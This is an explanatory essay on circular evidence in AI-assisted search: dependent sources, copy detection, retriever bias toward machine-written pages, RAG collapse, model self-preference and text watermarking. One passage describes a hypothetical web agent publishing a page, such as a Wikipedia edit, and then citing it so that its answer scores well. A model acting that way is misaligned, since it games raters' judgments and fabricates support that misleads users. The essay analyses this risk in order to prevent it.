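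For a page that the detector has passed, the miss rate matters more. If 23% of cited pages are machine-written and the detector misses 31.4% of those, about one in twelve of the pages it passes is machine-written. Even a perfect detector would not rule out circular evidence, because it would pass a page where a person had repeated a model's mistake in their own words, as the travel writer might have done with the date of the bridge.

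## Why several agreeing pages may count as one

In section 265 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, a man buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its report is true. Wittgenstein is discussing memory. Someone who can't remember when a train leaves might picture a page of the timetable, but if nothing can test the picture, it can't confirm the memory. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* pairs the newspaper example with the principle that a justification has to appeal to something independent.

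A rater who opens five citations and finds the same date on five differently worded websites could easily count them as five independent confirmations, even though all five may have taken the date from one source. Nobody would make this mistake with five copies of a newspaper, because the copies look identical.

### What each page adds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on how probable a claim is. In its odds form, it is

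odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader puts the odds that a bridge opened in 1931 at even, or 1 to 1. A typical travel page has a 60% chance of listing 1931 if that date is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, so one page listing 1931 raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

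If five independent pages all give 1931, the reader multiplies by 3 five times:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243.

The odds are now 243 to 1, or 99.6%. Pages that agree can still be independent, since only their errors have to be unrelated.

Now suppose four of the pages are copies of the fifth. Once the original gives 1931, the copies will too, whether or not the date is correct. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1 however many copies the reader finds.

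Readers usually don't know whether a page is a copy. If the second page has a 50% chance of being copied from the first, it will give 1931 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the date is right, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is wrong. Its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, so the two pages together give odds of 4 to 1. Two pages that were certainly independent would give 9 to 1, so even a moderate suspicion of copying removes most of what the second page would have added.

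### Partly dependent sources

Many sources are neither copies nor fully independent. Two travel writers may have visited the same town separately but read the same guidebook. Statisticians often describe such cases by the correlation r between the errors of any two sources, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With n sources of equal quality,

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

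The formula comes from averaging measurements. The average of ten independent measurements has a tenth of the variance of one, but correlated errors don't cancel out as well, so the variance falls by less. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent sources, and a hundred count as 1.98. The total can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, which is 2 here. A reader who already has ten such sources therefore gains almost nothing from ninety more, and would gain much more from a single source outside the group.

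If ten sources each have a likelihood ratio of 3 and their correlation is 0.5, they count as about 1.8 independent sources and together multiply the odds by roughly 3^1.8, or about 7. Ten independent sources would multiply the odds by 59,049. This calculation is only an approximation for a yes-or-no claim, and the correlation between web pages is hard to estimate in practice because someone would have to compare the pages' errors on many questions with known answers.

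### Copies that still add something

A copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 only if the copier was as likely to repeat the claim if it was false as if it was true. Suppose a local historian reads a date on the travel page and checks the town's records before repeating it. If she repeats 90% of the correct dates she checks and 30% of the wrong ones, her article has a likelihood ratio of 90/30 = 3. It therefore counts as much as another independent page, even though she first saw the date on the travel page.

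A copier can add evidence without doing any research. An engineer might leave a bridge's 1930s date out of his article because he knows that nobody built bridges of that design then. If he would omit half of the wrong dates but none of the correct ones, he is twice as likely to repeat a correct date as a wrong one, so his repetition has a likelihood ratio of 2. An automated site that republishes everything has a ratio of 1, so its repetition adds no evidence.

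The same reasoning applies to a machine-written page. Models get many dates right, so a model's answer can be good evidence for someone who hasn't seen it. If its answer that the bridge opened in 1931 has a likelihood ratio of 3, the first page to publish it also has a ratio of 3 for that reader. The page has a ratio of 1 for anyone who already has the model's answer, including the model itself.

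Ten pages by the same model can add a little evidence, because they show how consistently it gives 1931, and a model that always gives the same year is probably right more often than one whose answers vary. But the pages contain nothing beyond what the model learned in training unless someone added new information to one of them. The publisher might have given the model a scan of the town's records, for example, or an editor might have telephoned the town hall. Such a page could be excellent evidence, but a reader usually can't tell it from one that a model wrote from its training alone.

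### The Brazilian aardvark

People created circular evidence on the web long before chatbots did. Eric Randall's 2014 New Yorker article *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* describes one well-documented case.

In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. He and his brother had seen coatis at the Iguaçu Falls in Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks. As a joke, he added that the coati was also known as "a Brazilian aardvark". He gave no source, since he had made the name up.

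Nobody removed the nickname from Wikipedia, and about a year later Breves found it on hundreds of websites about coatis. The Independent, the Daily Mail and a University of Chicago Press book also used it. By the time Randall wrote his article, Wikipedia cited a 2010 Telegraph article for the nickname, so a reader who followed the link would have found a national newspaper supporting the claim.

The evidence for the nickname had grown from one anonymous edit to two newspapers, an academic book and an encyclopedia with a reference. Assuming none of these writers checked whether Brazilians really used the name, each later source had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Randall could trace the claim because a Google search found no use of the phrase before Breves's edit and Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every change. A chatbot's answer to a travel writer leaves no such public record.

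Repeating a false claim, such as the wrong opening date for a bridge, usually doesn't make it true. A nickname is an exception, because it can become true through repetition. By 2014 some people really did call the coati a Brazilian aardvark.

### Whether people discount copies

Readers would be fairly safe from circular reporting if they gave less weight to sources with a common origin. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether they do. In their first experiment, 240 Americans read short invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that it would continue to improve. There were three groups:

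- One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and one pessimistic article.
- Another read the same five articles, except that the optimistic ones all cited the same expert.
- A baseline group read only one optimistic and one pessimistic article.

People who read about four optimistic experts were 15 points more confident than the baseline group. Those who read about the same expert four times were 13 points more confident, and the 2-point difference was not statistically significant. Most participants had noticed the repetition, because they could pick out from a list which experts the articles had cited. The result was the same among people who identified every expert correctly.

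The participants may have assumed that journalists check their experts, so each article would add evidence. To test this, Yousif and colleagues replaced the articles with student essays about a Swedish tax policy, and all the supporting essays used the same six facts. The gains were 12 points for separate sources and 11 for a single source. This makes checking a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since four students might have chosen the same source because it was the most persuasive.

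In another version, participants first said which kind of agreement they would find more believable. Half chose articles with separate sources, a third thought both kinds equally believable, and 16% chose articles with the same source. Among those who preferred separate sources, the gains were 20 points for separate experts and 14 for one repeated expert. This 6-point difference was again not significant, but the groups were small, and the gap may mean that some participants partly followed their stated preference.

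The illusion nearly vanished in the last experiment, in which students reported whether there was a bear at their school. Four articles that quoted different witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while four that quoted the same witness raised it by only 4. People evidently understand that an eyewitness interviewed by several newspapers is still one source, but they may be less sure whether the same is true of an economist quoted by several newspapers.

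Later research partly supports that explanation. Saoirse Connor Desai and other psychologists at the University of New South Wales repeated the tax experiment but told some participants that the separate sources had used different data and methods. According to the university's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?*, these participants found separate sources more convincing than a repeated one. The researchers got a similar result with invented election polls when the pollsters had clearly worked independently. So participants in the original study may have undervalued the separate experts because they suspected that all economists use the same figures. But they still gave the repeated source too much weight, perhaps because repetition made its claim familiar or because they thought everyone was citing the best expert.

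In *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022) showed participants four tweets about each of 12 real claims, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged. In two experiments, it made no difference whether the tweets shared four different sources or the same one. It seemed to matter in the third, where the people tweeting said they had formed their opinions after reading the source. However, the statistical model that included independence beat the one without it by only 2 points on a score of over 11,000, and people who read arguments against a claim were moved more by one repeated source than by four different ones. This is thin evidence that people noticed the difference and used it well.

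People also differ in how much they weigh the independence of sources. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (Alister, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) tested 78 Americans on 60 claims and found that most were not swayed by whether a consensus came from independent sources. Only 23% consistently found independent sources more convincing, according to *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025).

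The latter study showed people up to ten posts supporting genetically modified crops, instead of the usual three or four. After the first four, confidence had risen about equally whether the posts cited different experts or the same one. After that, it kept rising when the experts differed but levelled off when the same expert was repeated. A second experiment, with posts opposing the crops, produced similar results. Connor Desai and colleagues conclude that people do respond to independence once they have seen enough repetition to notice it. However, both experiments used the same topic, on which most people have no strong views.

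All these experiments made the shared origin easy to see. Every post in the crops study named its expert, and the researchers excluded participants who could not remember whether there had been one or several. A rater reading three websites about a bridge may not be able to tell that they share an origin if none of them cites a source for the date. She may know that copies count for less and still count all three as independent sources. An automated judge might do no better, since repetition also affected the models that Schuster and colleagues tested.

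### Finding copies by their mistakes

Readers may still be able to detect copies by their shared errors. Teachers detect copying between pupils the same way. If two pupils both write that seven times eight is 56, they may both know their tables, but if both write 53, one has probably looked at the other's paper.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), turned this idea into an algorithm for databases. In their example, five sources list where five computer scientists work, and only source A is right about all five.

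| Scientist | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

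Sources D and E copied from source C, and E made a mistake in copying. A majority vote therefore gives the wrong answer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. But C, D and E share three errors, while A and B agree only where both are right.

The algorithm compares how likely such agreements are with and without copying. Suppose independent sources are wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. These are the settings that Dong and colleagues used for their test on real data, and their formulas then give the following probabilities for any one question:

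| Two sources give | If independent | If one copies the other | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

C and D share two correct answers and three wrong ones, so the ratios multiply to 1.2² × 400³, or about 92 million. Even if the prior odds of copying were only 1 to 4, copying is now practically certain. A and B share three correct answers and differ on two, so their ratios multiply to 1.2³ × 0.2², or about 0.07, and they are probably independent.

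If the algorithm ignores D and E, a vote among the other three gets everyone right except Carey, for whom they give three different answers. The algorithm then chooses A's answer because A has been the most accurate about the other people. In general, the algorithm doesn't ignore copiers completely, because they may have looked up some entries themselves. With the settings above, a source that copies from one other source counts as a fifth of a vote.

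However, recognising a shared error requires the right answer, which is what the algorithm is meant to find. It therefore starts with rough estimates, then alternately re-estimates which sources copied and which claims are true until the results settle.

Dong and colleagues tested how copying affects a majority vote, using the author listings for 1,263 computer science books at 877 online bookstores. They checked the results for 100 books against their covers. A majority vote was right for 71% of them. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also allowing for each store's accuracy raised it to 87%. The ten stores that others seemed to copy most were large but not especially reliable. A vote among those ten was right only 58% of the time.

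The researchers also simulated attacks in which a group of sources, placed among 25 honest ones, agreed to spread false values. A thousand sources that copied everything from one another could not get a single false value accepted. But four attackers were enough when their original source was otherwise accurate and the others used random values for 20% of their remaining entries. Spreading five false values this way took more than 700 attackers. A group of generally reliable sites could therefore get the algorithm to accept one false claim much more easily than several.

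### Paraphrase and shared training text

The bookstore listings were neat tables, whereas web pages are mostly prose. Rewording a page doesn't change its claims, so comparing claims should in principle detect copies better than searching for identical sentences. But a program first has to recognise that "traffic first crossed in the spring of 1931" and "the 1931 bridge" give the same date. If it misreads some pages, it will find false disagreements that make copies look independent.

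Short articles also offer little to compare. Dong and colleagues looked for copying only between bookstores that had at least ten books in common, but two travel articles about a town may share only three or four facts that anyone can check. If those facts are correct, sharing them is almost no evidence of copying. Even ten shared correct answers have a combined likelihood ratio of only 1.2^10, or about 6. So a model that is usually right may write many pages whose common origin the algorithm can't detect, and its occasional mistake will seem to have several independent sources.

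Language models can give the same answer without copying each other, because developers train them on much of the same web text. Two models from different companies may both output 1931 because their training data included the same old guidebook. Looking for the page that copied would be pointless here, but the algorithm can still detect the dependence because its formula responds to shared errors, whether or not one source copied directly from the other.

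Some mistakes are also so natural that people make them independently. The ratio of 400 for a shared error assumes 100 equally likely wrong answers, and it falls to about 8 if a question has only two wrong answers. Many people who have never read each other's work believe that humans use a tenth of their brains, so two pages that repeat this are not necessarily copies. Their writers may both have picked it up from the general culture, which is also a common origin, but comparing the two pages can't identify it.

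The method also needs enough independent sources to show which answers are wrong. In one simulation with ten independent sources and nine copiers, Dong and colleagues set the independent sources to be wrong 90% of the time. These sources seldom agreed with one another, so the algorithm accepted the copied values as true and favored the copiers. Adding more independent sources solved the problem in the simulation, but there may be no more to add for an obscure bridge.

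## How a model's own text returns to it as evidence

When the only pages about an obscure bridge are copies of one another, their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right. It is even weaker evidence for a chatbot if the chatbot wrote the text they copied. A *self-authored reference* is a retrieved page written by the same model that is now answering. This is the simplest form of circular evidence, but a model's mistakes can also come back to it through other models and through the people who rate its answers.

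### Routes back to the model

In the bridge example, a travel site publishes a model's answer, a search engine stores the page, and the model later cites it. The model may even help find the page. Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT inherited GPT-3's biases and that these influenced how it searched. A model that would give 1931 from memory may include that year in its query, which brings up pages that repeat it.

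A page written by a related model can be almost as circular. A content farm might write its articles with a developer's cheapest model, while the same developer's best model answers people's questions. An article may then contain the same mistake as an answer and appear to confirm it.

An agent that can post on websites could also publish the page it cites, as in the Wikipedia edit that Nakano and colleagues imagined. The agent would not need to plan such an edit or copy it from a human demonstrator. They thought that if a model made one by chance during training and its answer then scored well, reinforcement learning would probably make the behaviour more common.

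WebGPT could not post anything, so its makers judged the risk very low. But they wanted developers to meet a higher burden of proof before giving more capable models access to the live web, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests to catch this kind of behaviour early.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who can't judge a claim may ask a chatbot about it. If the chatbot is the model she is rating, or a closely related one, its agreement adds little evidence for the claim. She may not know which model wrote the answers in front of her.

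*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) was among the first papers to estimate how often paid online workers use language models. The researchers offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar to summarise the abstract of a medical paper, and received 46 distinct summaries. They then trained a detector on older summaries by people and new ones by ChatGPT. It classified between 33% and 46% of the workers' summaries as machine-written, depending on the threshold. Five workers had typed their summaries without pasting anything, and the detector correctly classified all five summaries as human-written.

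A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), found that about 33% to 35% of 161 workers on Prolific, another platform, used a language model. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the rate fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use one and showed them the text as an image so they couldn't copy it.

The researchers chose summarising because it is hard work for a person and easy for a chatbot. Across ordinary tasks the rate seems to be far lower. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 tasks they had submitted. ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers used it for at least one. The true rate may be higher, because the study could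 not track the use of other chatbots, or lower, because it included only people who used ChatGPT every week.

These workers were taking part in research, not rating a model's answers for its developer, but some of the details are still relevant to rating. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector does not check because it screens only free text. Assistance was also more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and comparing two answers with their references is a long task. Workers risked little by using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions where the instructions had forbidden AI and a payment decision had been made, and the researchers running those studies paid for all 60.

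The average rate of use may matter less than who the heavy users are. In Sehgal's study, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. WebGPT's five busiest contractors supplied about half of its comparisons, or roughly a tenth each, so if one of them had checked every answer with a chatbot, about a tenth of the data would have been affected. Such heavy use was unusual among the Prolific workers, only 13.5% of whom had help on at least 2% of their submissions.

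### Graders that share the model's mistakes

Using a language model as a grader can make evidence circular even if nobody consults a chatbot. Suppose a grader approves 90% of correct dates and 20% of wrong ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which makes it useful evidence that a date is correct. If the grader learned from the same guidebook as the model and approves 75% of the model's wrong dates, the ratio falls to 1.2, and its approval provides almost no evidence.

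In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) ran a search experiment in which GPT-5-nano wrote the pages and the answers, and a more capable model, GPT-5-mini, graded them. They hoped that using a different model as the grader would reduce the risk of a model favouring its own output. But both models belong to the same family and may well have learned many of the same mistakes. The grader also had reference answers validated by people, which were a better safeguard, but graders of open-ended answers usually lack them.

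### How one page can be enough

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model tends to say that the bridge opened in 1931. Independent pages repeat this error 2% of the time, and machine-written pages repeat it 60% of the time. A search returns ten pages at random from a pool in which a share m is machine-written. The chance that at least one of them supports the error is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × (1 − m) − 0.6 × m)^10.

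| Machine-written share of the pool | Average number of the ten pages with the error | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 56% |
| 35% | 2.2 | 92% |

The second and third shares are the ones Pew found for all sampled pages and for dated pages published since ChatGPT's release.

Even in the last row, an average of almost eight of the ten pages do not repeat the error, so someone who read all ten would have a fair chance of noticing that something was wrong. But a model that picks its own citation needs only one page with the wrong date, and a rater who opens that page will find that it supports the answer.

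The example treats the machine-written pages as independent, but they may all repeat one answer. If they do, and that answer has a 60% chance of being wrong, the last two chances fall to 50% and 64%. The error turns up in fewer searches, but when the answer is wrong, every machine-written page in the results repeats the error.

The example also assumes that the search engine picks pages at random. If it favours machine-written pages, their share of the results will be higher than their share of the pool.

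### Search tools that favour machine-written text

The older way to search a collection counts how often the query's words appear in each text, giving more weight to rare words. BM25 is the standard formula for this. A *neural retriever* turns the query and each text into lists of numbers and ranks the texts by how well their numbers match the query's, so it can find a relevant passage that shares no words with the query.

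In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether retrievers treat human and machine-written text alike. They took two collections of passages, one of scientific abstracts and one from Wikipedia, and had a language model rewrite each passage without changing its meaning. Retrievers did about equally well searching only the originals or only the rewrites. When both were in the same collection, neural retrievers tended to rank the rewrite higher. This bias was even stronger in neural re-rankers, which set the final order of the first results.

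Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result but disagreed about its cause. All the neural retrievers they reproduced it with had been trained further on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant, so Xion and Nejdl compared retrievers before and after this training.

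Before it was trained on MS MARCO, the retriever Contriever favoured human writing. On the scientific abstracts, it ranked the human version of a relevant passage first for 27.7% of questions and the machine-written version first for 22.7%. After the training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Another retriever, E5, at first strongly favoured machine-written text on the abstracts and human text on Wikipedia. After the same training, it favoured machine-written text on both. Neural retrievers therefore don't inherently favour machine-written text, but the bias may be common in practice because so many of them are trained on MS MARCO.

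In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance judgements favoured machine-written text on every dataset, with a statistically significant difference in 61 of the 70 retriever-dataset pairs. Results for the other eight were mixed.

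Huang and colleagues think retrievers learn a shortcut from their training data. The passages that people marked as relevant were, on average, more fluent and used more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to rank fluent passages higher will rank machine-written ones higher too. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) had already linked the bias to perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict and is usually lower for machine-written text.

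The evidence that perplexity causes the bias is weak. Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between a passage's perplexity and its ranking score. When Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own internal representations, it predicted relevance little better than chance. The evidence that training causes the bias is much stronger than the evidence for any one feature of the text.

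Keyword search does not consistently favor either human or AI-generated text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). Commercial search engines also use links and other signals that these experiments leave out. Graphite found that AI-generated articles made up a smaller share of Google's top results than of its results overall, so a bias in one component may not carry through to the final ranking.

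### When machine-written pages fill the results

Yu and colleagues at the South Korean search company Naver tracked machine-written pages from the pool of pages being searched to the search results and then to the answer. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each from Google. They then had GPT-5-nano write 20 more pages per question, each time giving it a random selection of the original pages and telling it to combine them as a search optimisation specialist would.

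The researchers added these pages to the pool one at a time, so that after 20 rounds two thirds of it was machine-written. Either BM25 or a language model chose the top ten results, and GPT-5-nano used them to write an answer with citations. In each cell below, the first figure is for BM25 and the second for the language model.

| Machine-written share of the pool | Share of the top ten | Share of citations | Correct answers |
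|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 68.2% / 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% / 45.1% | 56.1% / 52.7% | 69.5% / 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% / 76.0% | 76.8% / 78.5% | 69.1% / 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% / 80.0% | 87.0% / 81.7% | 67.7% / 70.2% |

When 67% of the pool was machine-written, about 80% of the results and 82% to 87% of the citations were too. In the end, BM25 favoured these pages as much as the language model did, probably because the writing instructions included distinctive keywords from the original pages. A search-optimised page can therefore gain an advantage without bias in a neural retriever.

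Accuracy hardly changed. The machine-written pages were correct more often than the originals (66.8% compared with 51.7%), perhaps because each combined several pages and was more likely to include the answer. Yu and colleagues call the result "deceptively healthy". A developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice that most of the evidence now consisted of rewordings of the same ten pages.

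They also tested deliberately misleading pages. GPT-5-nano wrote these without seeing the originals, and a second step replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. With BM25, these pages made up 24% of the top ten results when they were half of the pool, and 19% when they were two thirds. The language model kept almost all of them out of the results. With either method, at most 0.5% of the citations in the answers went to a misleading page.

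When BM25 ranked the pages, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the misleading pages, but it may be partly noise, because accuracy also moved between 66.6% and 69.0% when the language model ranked the pages, even though almost no misleading pages reached the results.

It is also unclear why the language model rejected the misleading pages. It may have detected the false details, or the pages may have suited the questions less well because their writer had not seen the originals. The model might accept a misleading page more often if it were based closely on good sources. This matters for an error like the wrong date of the bridge, which would appear in an otherwise accurate article.

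The same model wrote the pages and the answers in this experiment, but the process was not fully circular because the model based the pages on documents from the web, not on its own earlier answers or on pages from a previous round. The researchers also chose the 67%, so the experiment shows what would happen at that level, not whether the web is near it.

### Answers that feed on themselves

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), two researchers at Graphite, fed a model's answers back to it. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for answering from retrieved documents.

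They began with questions for which ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited at least five pages. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from the text of those pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, under instructions not to change what the answers said. These articles became references for the next round, in one of three ways:

- In Replace All, ten rounds long, new articles replaced every reference in each round.
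- In Replace One, which lasted 20 rounds, one new article replaced one of the original pages in each round, until none were left.
- In Search, which lasted 30 rounds, each new article joined a pool with all the original pages, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages.

Most of the questions asked for a comparison, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" Druck and Smith counted such a question as *collapsed* when all ten answers in a round named exactly the same people or things. The rest were open questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. They counted these as collapsed when another language model judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases.

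Of the 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. With GPT-5.2 Chat, the three designs gave these results:

| Design | Comparisons collapsed, start → end | Open questions collapsed, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed on most questions in the Replace One design. As a control, Druck and Smith ran the process without adding any of the model's articles. The answers then varied only as much as expected from random sampling, so repetition alone does not explain the collapse.

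After an article had replaced just one of the original pages, 23% of the comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% after articles had replaced all of them.

Chance partly determined what the answers converged on. In the Twitch example, the streamer xQc appeared in half of the first answers and in all of the later ones, while Ninja was common at first and then disappeared. When Druck and Smith ran the same question nine times, the answers settled on a different set of streamers each time. Someone who saw only the last round would find ten answers that agreed completely, each with citations, and could easily mistake this for expert consensus.

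Answers can converge without being wrong. Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer, because a model should give the same answer to those every time, so their experiment doesn't test whether an error such as a wrong date would spread in the same way. Yu and colleagues used factual questions but never fed the answers back. A false claim might spread more slowly than a list of favourites if the original pages plainly contradicted it, or just as fast if they didn't mention the subject.

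The simulated web is also harsher than the real one in some ways, because only the model publishes anything new. In the Search design, a pool that began with ten original pages would end up about three quarters written by the model. Druck and Smith expect machine-written pages to become more common online, which is plausible, but people will keep publishing too, and fresh reporting could keep the answers varied.

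The researchers also removed the web addresses so that these would not bias the model. This makes the test cleaner, but the model could not favour a newspaper it recognised over an article from an unknown site, as experiments with named sources suggest many models would. Finally, the two simpler designs assume that a search would find the model's articles.

Other choices made collapse less likely. Druck and Smith say they avoided settings that sped it up, such as short answers and larger passages in the Search design, but they did not try prompts meant to prevent it. Axios notes that the work is not peer-reviewed and that Graphite has a stake in AI search. OpenAI told Axios that it was constantly refining its search indexing, its ranking and the behaviour of its models, but that leaves open whether its products filter out their own text.

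### Whether models prefer their own writing

In the second round of Replace One, the model's own article competed with complete original pages. Druck and Smith found that the model cited its own article 38.9% of the time. It cited human-written originals 7.4% of the time and originals that the detector GPTZero identified as machine-written 9.4% of the time, so being machine-written made little difference by itself.

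The model cited its own articles more often than others even after Druck and Smith accounted for differences in quality scores. They had GPT-5.2 score every reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and how directly it answered the question. The model's own articles scored higher on most of these, and much higher on directness. Among the 193 references with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the others 13.3% of the time. In a regression that adjusted for all eight scores, self-authorship raised the citation rate by 26 percentage points.

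Druck and Smith interpret this as a sign of self-preference. They cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own output when grading. But Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model responds to its own style or to content that matches the answer it would have given anyway.

Another, simpler explanation is that the model wrote its article from an answer that had drawn on all the original pages. That one article therefore contained most of what the next answer needed, and citing it was the shortest way to support several claims. The scores for thoroughness and directness may measure only part of this advantage.

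Druck and Smith propose two ways to make the test fairer: including an article that a different model wrote from the same pages, or including one that the same model wrote with a different conclusion. If the different model's article did equally well, the result would reflect a preference for convenient summaries rather than for the model's own writing. This distinction matters little for circular evidence, because in both cases one page that adds no new information displaces several that might have been independent.

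### Retraining and retrieval

Druck and Smith took the word "collapse" from research on training. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on generated text can suffer *model collapse*, in which their output becomes less varied and eventually no longer resembles the original training data.

Druck and Smith use a die to explain the cause. Someone who rolls a fair die ten times has a 16% chance of never rolling a 2. If that happens and they make a new die that matches those ten rolls, the new die can't produce a 2, and neither can any later die made from its rolls. A model trained on a sample of another model's text can lose rare words and opinions in the same way. It may also fit the sample poorly, which adds more errors.

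Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so deleting a page the model wrote removes that page's influence as soon as the search engine drops its stored copy. Retraining a model to remove what it learned from such a page is much harder. But retrieved text also affects answers sooner, since model collapse needs at least one new round of training, whereas AI Overviews repeated Lily Ray's invented Google update within 24 hours. Each retrieved page also has far more influence on an answer than a page in the training data, because the model answers from perhaps ten pages but trains on an enormous amount of text.

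The effects of retrieval and training can reinforce each other. If retrieval makes a model's answers more alike and people publish those answers, the next model will have less varied text to train on.

### Adding the reward

None of these experiments trains a model on ratings of the answers it gave. Yu and colleagues and Druck and Smith kept their models fixed, and the retriever studies measured only rankings. The full circle is therefore an inference from its parts:

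1. A model gives a wrong date, and someone publishes it.
2. A search tool returns the page when another person asks about the bridge.
3. The model repeats the date and cites the page.
4. A rater or grader prefers this answer because the page supports it.
5. Training makes such answers more likely, and people publish some of them.

The first step is easy to believe, given how many new articles are machine-written. There is good evidence that the second and third steps can happen, and raters do seem to trust answers more when they come with references. The link from the fourth step to the fifth is doubtful.

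If the results also include a page with the right date, a correct answer can cite that page, and the rater has no reason to favour the wrong answer. The error gains an advantage only when it is easier to support than the truth, as it may be for an obscure bridge. Suppose raters then follow their instructions and choose the wrong answer 70% of the time because it is better supported. Under the usual formula, the reward model learns to score that answer about 0.85 points higher than the correct one.

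One such comparison would probably do little to fix the year 1931 in the model's memory. Developers train on thousands of questions, and the reward model learns what the preferred answers have in common, in this case a page that supports them. Training is therefore more likely to strengthen a habit of finding some page that agrees with the answer. That habit would affect questions no rater had seen, and it would be stronger in a model trained on the live web, as WebGPT was, because its search results could already include pages based on an earlier version's answers.

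## Keeping circular evidence out of the feedback

A developer who trains a model on the live web can try to prevent circular evidence by marking the model's text so that search tools recognise it later, excluding suspect pages from search results, tracing claims to their origins, or changing what raters do. No single method would catch every wrong date that reappears in a cited source.

### Marking text as the model writes it

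A text *watermark* is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers can't see it, but a program with the right key can test for it.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark replaces the random numbers used to pick each word with numbers calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. The choices still look random, but anyone with the key can check whether the text fits the calculated numbers.

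Google DeepMind published the best-known version, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*, in 2024, and Anthropic uses a variant for Claude. It chooses each token (a word or part of a word) as follows:

1. The program combines the key with the previous few tokens, generally four, to make a seed.
2. From the seed, it gives each candidate token a list of scores, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. It draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher first score wins, and a tie is settled at random.
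4. The winners meet in further rounds, which use the second score, the third and so on, until one token is left.

To test a text, the program recalculates the scores of the tokens in it. Without a watermark they should average about 0.5. *TextSeal* (2026) turns the difference into a standard significance test:

Z = (S − N × μ) / (σ × √N).

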